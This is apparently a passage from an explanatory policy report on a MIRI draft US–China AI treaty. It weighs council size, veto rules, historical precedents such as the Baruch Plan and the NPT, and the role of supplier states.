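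| Middle-power draft | States with a fifth of output and population | Trade with the other members | The MIRI draft's system | Large training runs, under pressure |
| Sun | The United States and China | A shared rule | Nobody | Nothing beyond the 2024 statement |

### Two signatories or many

Rufo Guerreschi, who leads a campaign for a US–China AI treaty, wants Trump to revive the spirit of the Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed to the UN in June 1946. The plan would have put nuclear energy under an international authority, and the United States would have given up its bombs only after inspections were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed within months because of this disagreement. The MIRI draft avoids this problem because every member would stop large training runs at once and declare its chips within 120 days.

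Scher and colleagues argue for few parties mostly because of speed. A new training method could make a threshold obsolete in weeks, so they want as few governments as possible to have to approve a change. If each member of a council independently supports nine out of ten proposed changes and every member must consent, a council of two would pass 81% of them, a council of five 59%, and a council of fifteen 21%.

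But a larger council need not give everyone a veto. If a council of fifteen required ten votes, including those of the United States and China, it would still pass about 81% of changes, because at least eight of the other thirteen members would almost always agree. Real governments often object together, which would lower the figure. The UN Security Council has similar voting rules. Speed is therefore a reason to limit vetoes, but a weak reason to limit seats. Secrecy is a better reason to limit seats, since governments share intelligence more readily with one partner than with fourteen.

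Starting small could also give the two powers time to recruit others. By the draft's estimate, an American pause alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, while a US–China pause without global enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years. Singer (2026) likewise thinks the two countries have to lay the foundation for some protections that must be worldwide, such as better security at biological laboratories.

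Under the staged plan attached to the draft, the United States and China would first promise not to start AI cyberattacks on each other's power grids, banks and hospitals. They would then exchange confidential reports and give notice of large training runs, and only later negotiate limits. The incident channel agreed in September 2026 belongs to the second stage, but neither government has made the first-stage promise.

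The early stages resemble the 2014 US–China climate announcement, which left other countries to choose their own targets, but in the later stages other states would have to accept limits and a council that they had not helped to design. Latecomers would also be harder to satisfy than in 1968, when the superpowers could still change the text of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to win over Mexico or Italy. Once the US and China had signed, every concession to a holdout would mean reopening their deal.

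A two-member council also depends on relations between its members. The Quincy Institute, an American think tank that favours military restraint, argues that superpower cooperation underpinned nuclear non-proliferation and that rivalry is now eroding it. If relations between Washington and Beijing broke down over Taiwan, the draft's limits would stay in force, since both must agree to change them. But the Council could not order an inspection or replace the head of the technical body at the end of their term.

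The draft agreement cannot really begin with only two members, because MIRI lists Taiwan and the Netherlands among the necessary participants. Suppliers like these could ask for seats on the Council before the agreement took effect, when their refusal to join would hurt the two powers most.
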